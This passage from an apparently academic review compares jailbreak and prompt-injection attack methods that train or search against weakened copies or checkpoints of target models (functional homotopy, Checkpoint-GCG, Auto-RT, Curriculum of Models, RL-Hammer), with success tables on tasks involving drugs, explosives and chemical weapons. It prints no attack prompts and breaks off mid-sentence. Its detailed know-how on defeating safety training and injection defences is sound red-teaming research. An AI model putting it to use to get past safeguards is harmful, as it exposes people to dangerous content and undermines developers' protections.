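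The theorem covers the worst case across all possible models. It doesn't show that any particular safety-tuned model is hard to attack, and GCG's near-perfect success against Vicuna shows that some are easy. NP-hardness also describes how quickly a problem gets harder as it grows, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to find one short suffix.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer functional homotopy. It applies to any method that has to work on every model, and Wang and colleagues don't prove a limit on the number of iterations their own method needs. Only experiments can show whether weakened copies make the search faster. If they do, it must be because real models have some helpful structure that the theorem leaves out.

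### How much token gradients help

GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, but a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token can be a large one. Wang and colleagues tested how well gradients rank the possible replacements. For each of 20 harmful requests, they chose four random positions in the suffix, tried every token in the model's vocabulary at each position (32,000 tokens for three of the models and 128,256 for Llama-3), and recorded the true loss. They then compared the true ranking with the one the gradient predicted.

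Rank-biased overlap measures how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient rankings scored between 0.503 and 0.517 on the four models, and random rankings scored about 0.50. Wang and colleagues conclude that token gradients are only marginally better than chance. For adversarial changes to images, where each change is small, the score is typically above 0.90.

This conclusion is probably too strong. Two random rankings of 32,000 tokens would share only about two of their top 256 tokens, so a measure that focused on the top of the list would give them a score close to zero. A score of 0.50 implies that the measure gave about equal weight to every depth in the list, including the thousands of tokens that GCG never considers. GCG only needs some good tokens in its shortlist, because it checks the true loss of each candidate before choosing one. A gradient could help produce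 such a shortlist and still rank the rest of the vocabulary almost at random.

The attack results suggest that gradients help, at least against Llama-2. After 1,000 iterations against that model, GCG had succeeded on 63.5% of requests and random search on 37.5%. A GCG iteration takes 85% longer, so 500 of them take about as long as 925 iterations of random search. But GCG had already succeeded on 53.5% of requests after 500 iterations, well above random search's result after 1,000. On Llama-3, GCG reached 44.5% after 500 iterations and random search reached 47.0% after 1,000, so the gradient wasn't worth the extra time on that model.

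### The main experiment

Wang and colleagues tested functional homotopy on 200 requests, half from AdvBench and half from HarmBench, and used a fine-tuned Llama-2 model as the judge. They compared it with GCG, with the same random search run directly on the original model, and with AutoDAN, which starts with hand-written jailbreak prompts and improves them with a genetic algorithm. The table gives success rates after 500 and 1,000 iterations. All the searches on Mistral and Vicuna stopped at 500 iterations because success rates were already close to 100%.

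| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 53.5%, then 61.5% | 17.0%, then 19.5% | 100% | 98.0% |
| GCG | 53.5%, then 63.5% | 44.5%, then 59.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Random search | 28.0%, then 37.5% | 33.5%, then 47.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Functional homotopy | 86.5%, then 99.5% | 46.0%, then 76.5% | 99.5% | 100% |

The comparison with random search is the most informative because the two methods choose tokens the same way and differ only in the use of weakened copies. After 1,000 iterations, the curriculum raised the success rate by 62 percentage points on Llama-2 and 29.5 on Llama-3.

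Random search solved nearly every request on Mistral and Vicuna, so a curriculum had almost no room to improve the success rate. Wang and colleagues report that it did make the search faster.

The result for Llama-3 also depends on when the search stops. After 500 iterations, functional homotopy led GCG by only 1.5 points, or three requests out of 200. That lead is smaller than a discrepancy within the paper, which gives GCG's success rate on Llama-2 after 1,000 iterations as 63.5% in one table and 69.5% in another. Over the next 500 iterations, functional homotopy gained 30.5 points, compared with 14.5 for GCG. A curriculum uses its early iterations on weakened copies of the model, so a short search may end before the attacker has had much time on the original.

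### Whether suffixes carry over

Wang and colleagues examined hard requests on which GCG had failed and functional homotopy had succeeded, to see what the weakened copies contributed. They measured the loss on the original model of suffixes found on the weakened copies. This loss fell fairly steadily as the search moved through the checkpoints, so optimizing against the easier models also brought the attacker closer to jailbreaking the original. However, the method had succeeded on all of these requests, and suffixes may transfer less well on requests where it failed.

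Transfer in the other direction was less reliable. Wang and colleagues took 50 successful attacks on each original model and tried them on its weakened copies. The attacks usually worked on the copies of Vicuna but often failed on those of Llama-2 and Llama-3, even though the copies refused less than the originals. A suffix that works on a hard target therefore doesn't necessarily work on an easier one, although simple calculations of how much a curriculum saves often assume that it does. The working suffixes seem to change as the model's safety training weakens, which is a reason to move through the checkpoints gradually.

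The attack's success also seems to depend on how much the first copy has been weakened. For 25 of the hard requests on each Llama model, Wang and colleagues started the search from a less weakened copy, the 100th checkpoint for Llama-2 and the 150th for Llama-3. The attack succeeded on 13 requests for Llama-2 and six for Llama-3. Functional homotopy had solved all 25 for each model when it started from the 500th checkpoint, so starting from a weaker model seems to have helped a lot. Some of the drop may be chance, because Wang and colleagues chose requests that the method had already solved, and a second run from the 500th checkpoint might not have solved them all again. They present the results as evidence that the method is robust, since GCG had failed on all of these requests.

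They also added the curriculum to GCG and AutoDAN, again with 1,000 iterations.

| Search method | Llama-2, direct | Llama-2, with curriculum | Llama-3, direct | Llama-3, with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 37.5% | 99.5% | 47.0% | 76.5% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 99.0% | 59.0% | 77.5% |
| AutoDAN | 61.5% | 68.5% | 19.5% | 14.5% |

With the curriculum, random search did as well as GCG on both models. A good starting suffix apparently removed the need for gradients, and random iterations take less compute. AutoDAN gained little on Llama-2 and lost five points on Llama-3. Wang and colleagues note that its prompts all come from one family of hand-written jailbreaks and lack variety. If nothing in that family works on Llama-3, an easier model can't help the search find a prompt that does.

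### What the method costs

GCG's iterations take longer than functional homotopy's, so iteration counts understate GCG's running time. When both methods ran for 1,000 iterations, GCG had nearly twice as much search time. At roughly equal search times, the gap on Llama-3 is wider than in the main comparison, with GCG at 44.5% after 500 iterations and functional homotopy at 76.5% after 1,000.

They also leave out some of functional homotopy's computation. Training the checkpoints took about 20 minutes, compared with about an hour for 1,000 iterations on a single request. Spread over 200 requests, the training adds a negligible six seconds to each, but it would add a third to the total time for an attacker with only one request. These figures exclude the time needed to load each checkpoint, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason for skipping most of them.

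Storage is cheap but not trivial. The training used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of adjustments to them, so each checkpoint takes up only 49 megabytes. A full set of 768 would need about 37 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of Llama-2 itself, though the experiments used far fewer. (The paper is inconsistent about the training, which it describes as lasting 500 epochs in one place and 64 in another.)

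More seriously, when the search fails on an intermediate checkpoint, Wang and colleagues discard the suffix and don't count the iterations it used. The method may therefore have used many more than 1,000 iterations on some requests, and they don't report how many.

Doubling the iterations from 500 to 1,000 raised random search's success rate by 9.5 points on Llama-2 and 13.5 on Llama-3. If every further doubling had the same effect, a rough calculation suggests that random search would need about 90 times as many iterations to match functional homotopy on Llama-2, but fewer than five times as many on Llama-3. Uncounted iterations could therefore explain much of the gap between the two methods on Llama-3, but can't plausibly explain the gap on Llama-2. This is consistent with earlier results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose much longer random searches did far better on Llama-3-8B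 than on Llama-2-7B.

Another concern is that the checkpoints came from training on the same 200 requests that Wang and colleagues used for the test. This overlap is less serious here than it would be in a test of what a model had learned, because attackers know their own requests in advance and the final suffix still has to work on an unmodified model. It does limit what the experiment shows about new requests. An attacker who reused the old checkpoints might do worse, and training new ones would take more compute.

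Unlike random search alone, the method also requires the model's weights. An attacker who can weaken a model already has a copy that answers harmful requests directly, so the suffix is useful mainly for testing the original model, or for attacking another model whose weights are unavailable, if it also works there.

### A test on prompt injection defences

The same idea also did well in separate experiments with a better-matched baseline. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) studied defences that train a model to ignore instructions planted in its data. This training produces a series of checkpoints from the undefended model to the finished one, so nobody has to weaken the model to create easier targets. Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, runs GCG on selected checkpoints in order, starting each search from the suffix found in the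 previous one.

The attack had to make the model follow a harmless planted instruction to print a particular word. Yang and colleagues ran GCG directly on the finished model for the usual 500 steps, and again for as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used in total on the same example. They tested two defences, StruQ and the newer SecAlign, on 50 examples each.

| Defence and model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, matched steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
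|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

On the undefended models, both methods succeeded at least 98% of the time. As in the jailbreak experiments, the curriculum helped most where direct search did badly. Extra steps explain little of the gain against SecAlign, although the matched search may not always have used all its steps, because it could stop early if its loss had stalled for 250 steps.

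Yang and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on whether any warm start would work as well as the checkpoints. They started searches from a suffix that had worked on a different example against the SecAlign version of Llama-3. The success rate rose from 6% to 16%, far below the 88% for Checkpoint-GCG. Those searches had only 500 steps each, but running direct searches for longer had added only six points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from going through the checkpoints rather than from starting with a suffix that worked elsewhere. Neither this study nor the one by Wang and colleagues tried the checkpoints in a random order, so whether the order matters is untested.

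The number of checkpoints also mattered. Yang and colleagues kept only the checkpoints where training was changing the model most, and varied how strict the selection was. These results are for 20 examples against SecAlign on Llama-3.

| Checkpoints used | Success rate | Average total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 100% | 3,077 |
| 64 | 100% | 2,033 |
| 41 | 90% | 1,764 |
| 29 | 90% | 1,475 |
| 19 | 50% | 1,721 |
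| 12 | 45% | 1,213 |
| 5 | 20% | 798 |

With five checkpoints, the attack did only slightly better than direct search, which fits the theory that each problem has to be close to the next. Spacing also matters. Ten evenly spaced checkpoints reached 65%, but took more than twice as many steps as the 12 in the table. Wang and colleagues needed few jumps partly because their search, unlike a fixed schedule, switched to a smaller jump after each failure.

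The search spent most of its steps between the 10th and 50th checkpoints, where the defence was changing the model fastest. Yang and colleagues tested the suffixes from each stage on the finished model and found that, across this range, later suffixes shifted more of the model's attention from the user's request to the planted instruction. At about three seconds per step, an average attack with 102 checkpoints took roughly two and a half hours. Nearly half of the successful attacks needed fewer than 1,000 steps in total.

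An outside attacker wouldn't normally have a developer's checkpoints, but can sometimes make a substitute. Yang and colleagues blended the weights of the undefended and defended models in 51 different proportions and attacked the blends in order. This succeeded on 18 of 20 examples, in an average of 1,205 steps, but the attacker still needs both sets of weights. An attacker without access to the target's weights can only find a suffix on a related model and try it on the target. One suffix that worked across many prompts on SecAlign's Llama-3 also succeeded 63.9% of the time on a separately released model with a newer version of the defence. Suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen never worked on that newer model.

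Direct search may not be as weak as these comparisons suggest. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested GCG on released StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama-3-8B with different tasks, and reports success scores above 0.80 against StruQ on two benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them. Yang and colleagues themselves found that the original tests of both defences had underestimated GCG, probably because the code used different prompt formats for search and evaluation. A curriculum's advantage over direct search can therefore depend a good deal on how well the direct search is set up.

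The benefit was smaller when Yang and colleagues tried their method on jailbreaks. They gave Llama-3-8B additional safety training, saved the checkpoints and searched for suffixes of only five tokens. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 68% of requests, compared with 56% for direct GCG, but direct GCG had only 500 steps and the two methods' total steps were not matched. The first checkpoint also already refused harmful requests, so the search did not start with a really easy target. A much weaker first model might have helped more.

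All these targets are now old. Wang and colleagues first posted their paper in October 2024, and its four target models date from 2023 and 2024, as do the three that Yang and colleagues defended. The results show that weakened copies can make a failing suffix search succeed on models of that generation, but don't show whether they would on current ones. Burzyński and colleagues have since used weakened copies of newer open-weight models to train an attacker model that writes prompts, rather than to search for a suffix.

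## Training an attacker against weakened copies of the target

A suffix search carries a single suffix from one weakened copy of the target to the next, whereas a trained attacker model carries over its weights. Because these hold everything the attacker has learned about writing prompts, it can try a range of prompts on each new target. However, if it trains against a copy that hardly ever refuses, it may learn prompts that work only on that copy.

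### Early uses of weakened copies

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, trained a small attacker model against three weakened copies of a target, starting with the weakest. Before this, the attacker had learned to imitate 2,000 jailbreak prompts and then practised, without a target, writing varied prompts that kept the meaning of the original request. The researchers divided 5,000 harmful requests into three parts, one for each copy. A prompt earned a reward only if the current copy gave a harmful answer, with a bonus for being unlike the other prompts in its group. The attacker moved to the next copy after working through its share of the requests, regardless of how well it was doing.

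Under the strict definition, this isn't a curriculum attack, because all three training targets were weakened copies and the attacker never worked on the original objective. Its prompts had to transfer without further training, and many did. On HarmBench requests to eight models, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time on average, compared with 52% for the best of seven other methods. It succeeded on 62% of requests to GPT-4o and 36% of those to Claude 3.5, both of which have private weights. An attacker that skipped the imitation phase still averaged 56%.

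These figures describe the whole method. To isolate the curriculum's effect, Guo and colleagues also trained the same prepared attacker directly against the unweakened model and compared the rewards during training. Rewards rose steadily when the attacker trained against the three weakened copies, but not when it trained against the original. However, a model that refuses less will produce more rewards regardless of what the attacker has learned, and the comparison doesn't include success rates against the original model. It confirms that weakened copies provide feedback, but doesn't show whether that feedback was useful.

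Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-RT*, had earlier used a weakened copy without any stages. Their attacker writes a general strategy, which a second model applies to each harmful request. Every prompt then goes to both the original target and one weakened copy, and the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the copy's answer is safe,}\\ 1 & \text{if only the copy's answer is harmful,}\\ 2 & \text{if both answers are harmful.}\end{cases}$$

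The attacker gets some credit for a prompt that would otherwise count as a complete failure. This is a substitute reward rather than a curriculum, because both models contribute to the reward from the start and the objective never changes. However, an attacker will usually earn rewards of one before it earns rewards of two.

Auto-RT also ends an attempt early and applies a penalty if the strategy repeats an earlier one or the prompt has drifted from the request. Liu and colleagues tested the two features separately on ten models. The table gives success rates for five of them and the average for all ten.

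| Target | Plain reinforcement learning | With early stopping | With the copy's verdict | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 17.8% | 22.9% | 35.2% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.2% | 7.4% | 25.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.1% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.7% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Average of ten | 18.1% | 20.7% | 26.0% | 36.0% |

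Each figure is an average over the 100 strategies that did best on the test requests, which inflates every column. The copy's verdict added about 8 points by itself and 15 when combined with early stopping. The gains were large on Gemma-2-2B but close to zero on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama-2-13B, where plain reinforcement learning had the least success, the copy's verdict by itself raised the rate to only 6.8%.

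Liu and colleagues made a series of increasingly weakened copies of six targets and looked for prompts that worked on one copy but failed on a weaker one. Such reversals were rare up to a point and then became much more common. The last copy before this jump was the most useful for training the attacker, and weaker copies gave no further improvement. Liu and colleagues think that retraining beyond this point damages the model's ability to answer sensibly.

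By comparing results on a weakened copy and the original, an attacker can check an assumption behind most arguments for curricula, that a prompt which works on a harder target also works on easier ones. Wang and colleagues had found many exceptions with suffixes for the Llama models. In Auto-RT's tests, a prompt that failed on the weakened copy usually failed on the original too, at least when the copy was well chosen.

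A copy can sometimes be weakened without access to its weights. Liu and colleagues weakened copies of two models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, by changing their prompts instead of retraining them. Auto-RT succeeded about 15% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter model and about 14% against the other, compared with about 5% against each for plain reinforcement learning. Early stopping probably accounts for part of that gain.

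### How Curriculum of Models works

Auto-RT uses one weakened copy and no stages, while Jailbreak-R1 has stages but leaves out the original model. Curriculum of Models (Burzyński and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker against a series of weakened copies and then against the original. It builds on Li and Chowdhury's 2025 investigator models, which are attackers that take a description of a behaviour, such as a harmful answer or a made-up fact, and write prompts to elicit it. Li and Chowdhury reported success on every request in a subset of AdvBench.

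The attacker's developers first train one adapter, a small set of changes to the target's weights, that almost removes its refusals. If $W_0$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta W$ for the full change, the target at level $k$ has weights

$$W_k=W_0+\frac{k}{K}\,\Delta W,\qquad k=K,K-1,\dots,0.$$

With the default of $K=5$, there are six targets, which contain 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0% of the change. The last is the original model. The researchers need only one adapter for any number of targets, because they can scale it, whereas Guo and colleagues had to save copies at different points in training.

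At level $k$, the attacker tries to get the highest average score from the judge, just as in direct training, but against the weakened target instead of the original. At every step the attacker writes a group of $G=64$ prompts, the current target answers each one once, and the judge scores the answers as $s_1,\dots,s_G$. GRPO then updates the attacker. If

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}s_i\geq\tau,$$

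the next step uses the target at level $k-1$. The default threshold $\tau$ is 60 out of 100. A run lasts 400 steps, and once the attacker reaches the original target it spends all the remaining steps there.

A group can pass this threshold even if none of its answers would count as a success in the final test. The judge first checks that each answer is relevant and technically sound, then scores it by how many of six criteria it meets. If all 64 answers meet four of the six, the group averages 67 and the attacker moves on. The score is zero if the attacker refuses to write a prompt, or if the prompt contains part of the answer or asks for fiction. These rules stop the attacker from earning rewards for answers that the target didn't really provide.

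In one run on a chemical-weapon task, the average score dropped each time the target got harder, then recovered, and climbed well above 60 on the original target. Burzyński and colleagues also read the prompts from successive stages of another run. Early prompts set up openly adversarial scenarios, while later ones looked like more ordinary requests. The attacker evidently kept some features of its prompts and replaced others as the targets began to refuse more.

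### The propensity bound

In 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed another use for a weakened copy. The lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes its propensity bound as a lower limit on how often, and how fully, a model's responses meet a written description. An attacker can train on this limit without needing the original target to comply first.

For each prompt $x$, the program samples a response $y$ from a weakened copy. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability of that response under the copy and $p_M(y\mid x)$ its probability under the original. The reward is

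$$\lambda S(x,y)+\log p_M(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x),$$

where $S$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. The other two terms correct for the use of a copy. They lower the reward when the original would have been much less likely to give the same response.

Suppose the copy's answer gets the top score, which is 0 on the −100 to 0 scale that Burzyński and colleagues used. If the answer's log-probability is −100 under the copy and −130 under the original, the reward is −30. A second prompt gets an equally good answer whose log-probability is also −100 under the copy but −110 under the original, so its reward is −10. Training therefore favors the second prompt, even if the original would refuse both prompts every time.

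The reward is a lower bound in the following sense:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\lambda S+\log p_M-\log q\big]\;\leq\;\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_M}\big[e^{\lambda S}\big].$$

The right-hand side goes up when the original target gives high-scoring answers more often. To prove the inequality, we rewrite the right-hand average as an average over the copy's responses, then use the fact that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. When the attacker raises the left-hand side, it therefore raises the guaranteed minimum of the right-hand side.

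The guarantee may be weak because the correction will be heavily negative, even for a good prompt, if the copy phrases its answers in a way that the original never would. Transluce later added a second version that also samples a response from the original target and uses whichever reward is larger. The copy then provides feedback while successes are rare, and the original's answers provide it once some of them are good.

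The propensity bound avoids the main risk of a curriculum because the attacker always works towards prompts for the original target, but it may be harder to tune. Burzyński and colleagues tried 17 combinations of settings on a chemical-weapon task. The best, which used the second version with $\lambda=1.1$, succeeded on 19.9% of attempts. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.3 cut this to 0.8%, and the other 15 combinations never succeeded. One possible reason is that a low $\lambda$ gives the attacker too little incentive to get a harmful answer, while a high one outweighs the correction and encourages prompts that work only on the copy.

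They used the best setting in their main comparison. Their version weakened the target in a different way from Transluce's and used fewer attempts per training step, so its failures don't necessarily apply to Transluce's system.

### Results on single tasks

Burzyński and colleagues compared the curriculum, the propensity bound and direct training on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They tested Gemma with and without step-by-step reasoning. The attacker was always Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. With every method, a run had 400 training steps of 64 prompts each, or 25,600 prompts in total, and cost about $50.

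They trained three attackers from different random seeds for every combination of method, target and task, then drew 256 prompts from each to use on the original target. The table gives the average share of these single attempts that received full marks. The letters distinguish tasks within each class.

| Target | Task | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no reasoning | Drug A | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
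| | Drug B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| | Chemical weapon A | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| | Chemical weapon B | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Gemma, with reasoning | Drug A | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| | Drug B | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| | Chemical weapon A | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| | Chemical weapon B | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Explosive A | 0% | 0.1% | 26% |
| | Explosive B | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| | Drug C | 16% | 0% | 59% |
| | Drug D | 0% | 0.1% | 33% |

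The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 combinations, but three of its leads are tiny, with rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9% (two, three and seven successes in 768 attempts). Results also varied widely between runs. Against Gemma without reasoning, for example, the three attackers for chemical weapon A ranged from no successes to 26%. Every curriculum run against gpt-oss-120b produced some successes.

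The curriculum's low success rates on Gemma are mostly due to the strict standard, which requires an answer to meet all six of the judge's criteria. On drug A without reasoning, the curriculum's success rate was 0.4%, but 98% of the answers met at least one criterion and 79% met at least four, so the attacker had almost always got past the refusal. By contrast, in the 11 combinations where direct training had a success rate of zero, no answer met any criterion, so an easier standard would not have raised its success rate.

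If an answer has to meet only one criterion, the propensity bound does better than the curriculum on all three of explosive A, drug C and drug D. Between 86 and 98% of the answers it got from gpt-oss-120b met at least one criterion, compared with 83 to 93% for the curriculum. At four criteria the curriculum does better, with 75 to 89% compared with 1 to 37% for the propensity bound. The two methods differed on these tasks mainly in how complete their answers were.

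### How the choice of tasks affects the comparison

Burzyński and colleagues chose tasks for these experiments that were hard for the target. They lightly trained an attacker to stop it refusing, without reinforcement learning, and had it make about 5,100 attempts at each candidate task. They kept tasks on which the original target never gave a full-marks answer but a weakened copy often did. On these tasks, the attacker had between an 89% and an almost 100% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts against the weakened copy.

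This selection is a sensible way to study sparse rewards, but it favours the curriculum. Direct training began with the same lightly trained attacker, so the selection guaranteed that it would start with few or no successes. The selection also guaranteed the curriculum an easy first stage. The results show what a curriculum can do under these conditions, but they don't measure how often an attacker will meet them.

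Direct training started with one advantage: light training had already cut the attacker's refusal rate on a separate set of harmful requests from 91.8% to 1.6%. The curriculum attackers began without this preparation and had to learn to cooperate during reinforcement learning. But the light training did not change the target, and the attacker still needed a target that sometimes complied.

Direct training may still have received some feedback. A task with no successes in 5,100 attempts could have a true success rate as high as about 0.06%, which would give around 15 successes over a full training run. Answers with partial marks could also have helped. On drug C, direct training reached a 16% success rate.

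Burzyński and colleagues also ran an experiment without this selection, testing gpt-oss-120b on the four tasks they had picked as hard for Gemma.

| Task | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 86% | 0.1% | 81% |
| Drug B | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Chemical weapon A | 89% | 0% | 88% |
| Chemical weapon B | 91% | 0% | 88% |

Direct training did slightly better than a curriculum of weakened copies on three tasks but failed in all three runs on the fourth. This fits the view that a curriculum mainly helps when direct training gets no useful feedback. An attacker who can't tell in advance whether direct training will work might reasonably accept losing a few points on some tasks to avoid failing completely on another.

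### Why the propensity bound failed on single tasks

The propensity bound's poor results in single-task training surprised Burzyński and colleagues, partly because it did very well when they trained one attacker on several tasks. In 40 of its 48 single-task runs, the attacker was still refusing to write attack prompts at the end of training, and none of those attackers had any real success. A few of the refusals did work as jailbreaks, because the target responded to the subject they mentioned.

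Neither of two repairs matched the curriculum's 61% success rate on explosive B against gpt-oss-120b. The first was to start from the lightly trained attacker used in direct training. This eliminated the refusals, but only one of three runs had any success, at 7.8%. The second was to increase the group size from 64 to 256, to match the number of prompts per step in the multi-task runs. The attackers still refused at least 97.7% of the time, and none succeeded. Two of these runs lasted 100 steps and used as many prompts in total as a standard run, while the third lasted 200 steps and used twice as many.

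So neither the attacker's refusals nor the smaller groups can fully explain the problem. The sensitivity to $\lambda$ suggests that other settings might have worked, and the researchers had tuned $\lambda$ on a different task. The evidence so far suggests that the curriculum is easier to get working on a single hard task, but it doesn't show that the propensity bound can't work there.

### Step size and threshold

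To find out which parts of the curriculum mattered, Burzyński and colleagues varied one setting at a time on a chemical-weapon task outside the main comparison, using Gemma without reasoning. They ran each setting three times and measured the average score on the original target.

Large steps between targets caused the clearest failure. With $K=2$, the attacker trained on the fully weakened copy, then a half-weakened one, then the original. All three runs reached the original and then made no progress. The attackers had done well enough on the half-weakened copy to move on, but that hadn't prepared them for a target with its refusals fully restored. With $K=5$, where the last step removes only 20% of the weakening, scores were consistently high. Raising $K$ to 10 made no clear difference.

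Suffix searches seem to need much smaller steps between targets than trained attackers do. Yang and colleagues' attack on a prompt injection defence succeeded on just 20% of examples when they used only five checkpoints. A trained attacker may be able to take larger steps because it tries many different prompts on each new target, and only some of them have to work. The two experiments used different attacks and defences, so this comparison is only suggestive.

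The threshold mattered less, provided it wasn't too low. With $\tau=20$, one of the three runs got stuck before reaching the original target, probably because the attacker moved on before it had learned enough. Thresholds from 40 to 90 all gave high final scores, but at 90 the attacker spent nearly twice as many steps training against weakened copies before reaching the original as it did at 60.

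The third setting was a penalty that keeps the attacker close to its initial behaviour. At four times the default strength, two of three runs failed before they reached the original target, and the third scored lower than any other successful run. With no penalty, two of three attackers ended up writing almost the same prompt every time. Scores were still about as high as with a moderate penalty, although an attacker with so little variety might be expected to struggle when the target changed. The loss of variety would matter more to a developer who wanted to find many different weaknesses.

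These experiments didn't vary the order of the targets, so they can't separate the effect of rising difficulty from the effect of including easier targets. The failure at $K=2$ shows that the intermediate versions matter, but a random mixture of targets would also include them.

### What the judges disagreed about

The model gpt-oss-120b judged all these results and was also one of the targets. Five other models rescored a sample of 1,024 answers and agreed with it 77.7 to 89.6% of the time on whether an answer deserved full marks.

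Most of the five other judges gave Gemma's answers full marks more often than the original judge did, so the success rates for Gemma may be too low. All five were stricter than the original judge with gpt-oss-120b's answers. Models sometimes favour their own output, and Burzyński and colleagues advise reading the gpt-oss-120b figures as upper estimates. Those figures include the curriculum's best result in the main comparison, 61% on explosive B.

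DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strictest judge, usually disagreed because it did not count the procedure described as real. Language models can write technical instructions that sound plausible but would not work, and no human experts checked these. The sample also contained only answers obtained by curriculum attackers, so it can't show whether another judge would have ranked the three methods differently. This doubt does not apply to direct training's failures, since its answers hardly ever earned even partial marks.

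### Training on several tasks at once

The ranking changed when Burzyński and colleagues trained one attacker on several tasks. They started with the 48 tasks that Transluce had used for its own investigator agents, dropped one that even a weakened Gemma did badly on, and randomly chose eight for training. They used the other 39 to test whether the attacker could handle requests it had never seen. They did not select these tasks for difficulty.

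In the multi-task curriculum, each task has its own level, so the attacker may face the original target on one task while still training against a heavily weakened copy on another. GRPO compares each prompt only with others for the same task, so prompts for hard tasks aren't at a disadvantage to prompts for easy ones. A multi-task run cost about $200, four times as much as a single-task run.

The table gives average success rates on the 39 held-out tasks, again over three runs.

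| Target | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

The propensity bound was best on both targets and on the eight training tasks. The curriculum clearly beat direct training on Gemma but trailed it by two points on gpt-oss-120b, which is too small a gap to mean much with three runs. All three methods produced at least one attacker that could jailbreak these models on unfamiliar tasks, which a set of separately trained single-task attackers might not do.

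Both methods that did well on Gemma used a weakened copy. The results support using easier targets, but not putting them in sequence. Over a mixture of tasks, an attacker that learned from the copy's answers while training for the original did better than one that went through the levels one by one. Part of the reason may be that some of the curriculum's training is on versions of the model that don't appear in the final test.

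Training on a mixture of tasks can also make direct training work without a weakened copy. Transluce's researchers suggested that related tasks of varying difficulty form a curriculum. The attacker starts with a few successes on the easiest tasks, and GRPO reinforces whatever made those prompts work. If some of what the attacker learns also helps with harder tasks, it begins to succeed at them, and its groups of attempts at those tasks start to provide a training signal too.

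The results for gpt-oss-120b fit this account. Many of the 47 tasks were fairly easy on that model, since the lightly trained attacker could already get full-marks answers without reinforcement learning. Direct training on the mixture reached 56.4% on held-out tasks, although direct training on individual tasks had failed on three of the four hard ones. The high success rates on held-out tasks also show that what an attacker learns on one task can help with others, which the hypothesis requires.

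There are other possible explanations. A mixture gives the attacker more varied training, and it may teach a reluctant attacker to cooperate. All the propensity-bound attackers trained on several tasks learned to stop refusing, whereas most of those trained on one task did not. A direct test would replace the easiest tasks in the mixture with harder ones and keep the amount of training the same. If the hypothesis is right, direct training should do much worse on the hard tasks that were already in the mixture.

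On Gemma, the same eight training tasks were not enough for direct training. Two of its three runs had almost no success, so the average of 7.0% on held-out tasks comes almost entirely from the third, at about 21%. Chance may decide the outcome when the attacker rarely succeeds on even the easiest task. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about 6% of its groups of 64 attempts contain a success, and a run that gets a few of these groups early may start to improve while another never does. The curriculum and the propensity bound succeeded in all three runs.

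## Training an attacker against a series of different models

Making weakened copies of the target usually requires its weights, which the developers of most leading commercial models keep private. An attacker that can only query the target can instead train against other models, starting with one it can already jailbreak and moving on to more robust ones.

The main experiments on this approach concern prompt injection, in which planted instructions redirect an AI agent, rather than jailbreaking. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramer) points out that an injection has a more specific goal than a jailbreak. A jailbreak makes a model generally willing to comply, whereas an injection has to produce a particular action with the right details, such as a payment to the right account. A program can check for that action, so the results depend less on a judge's opinion. But the attacker normally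 gets no credit for coming close, so sparse rewards are more likely.

### A weak and a strong target together

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, first trained an attacker with plain GRPO. It reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without special defences, but stayed near zero against defended models. They also tried a two-step curriculum, training the attacker against Llama and then against GPT-4o. This failed too, because the attacker had adapted so closely to Llama that it still received almost no reward against GPT-4o.

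However, partway through training on Llama, the attacker occasionally wrote prompts that also worked on a defended model. An attacker that trains on an easy target until mastering it may therefore move on too late, after it has settled on prompts that work only on that target.

To reward such prompts when they appear, Wen and colleagues developed RL-Hammer, which tests every prompt on a weak model and a robust one from the start. The reward is

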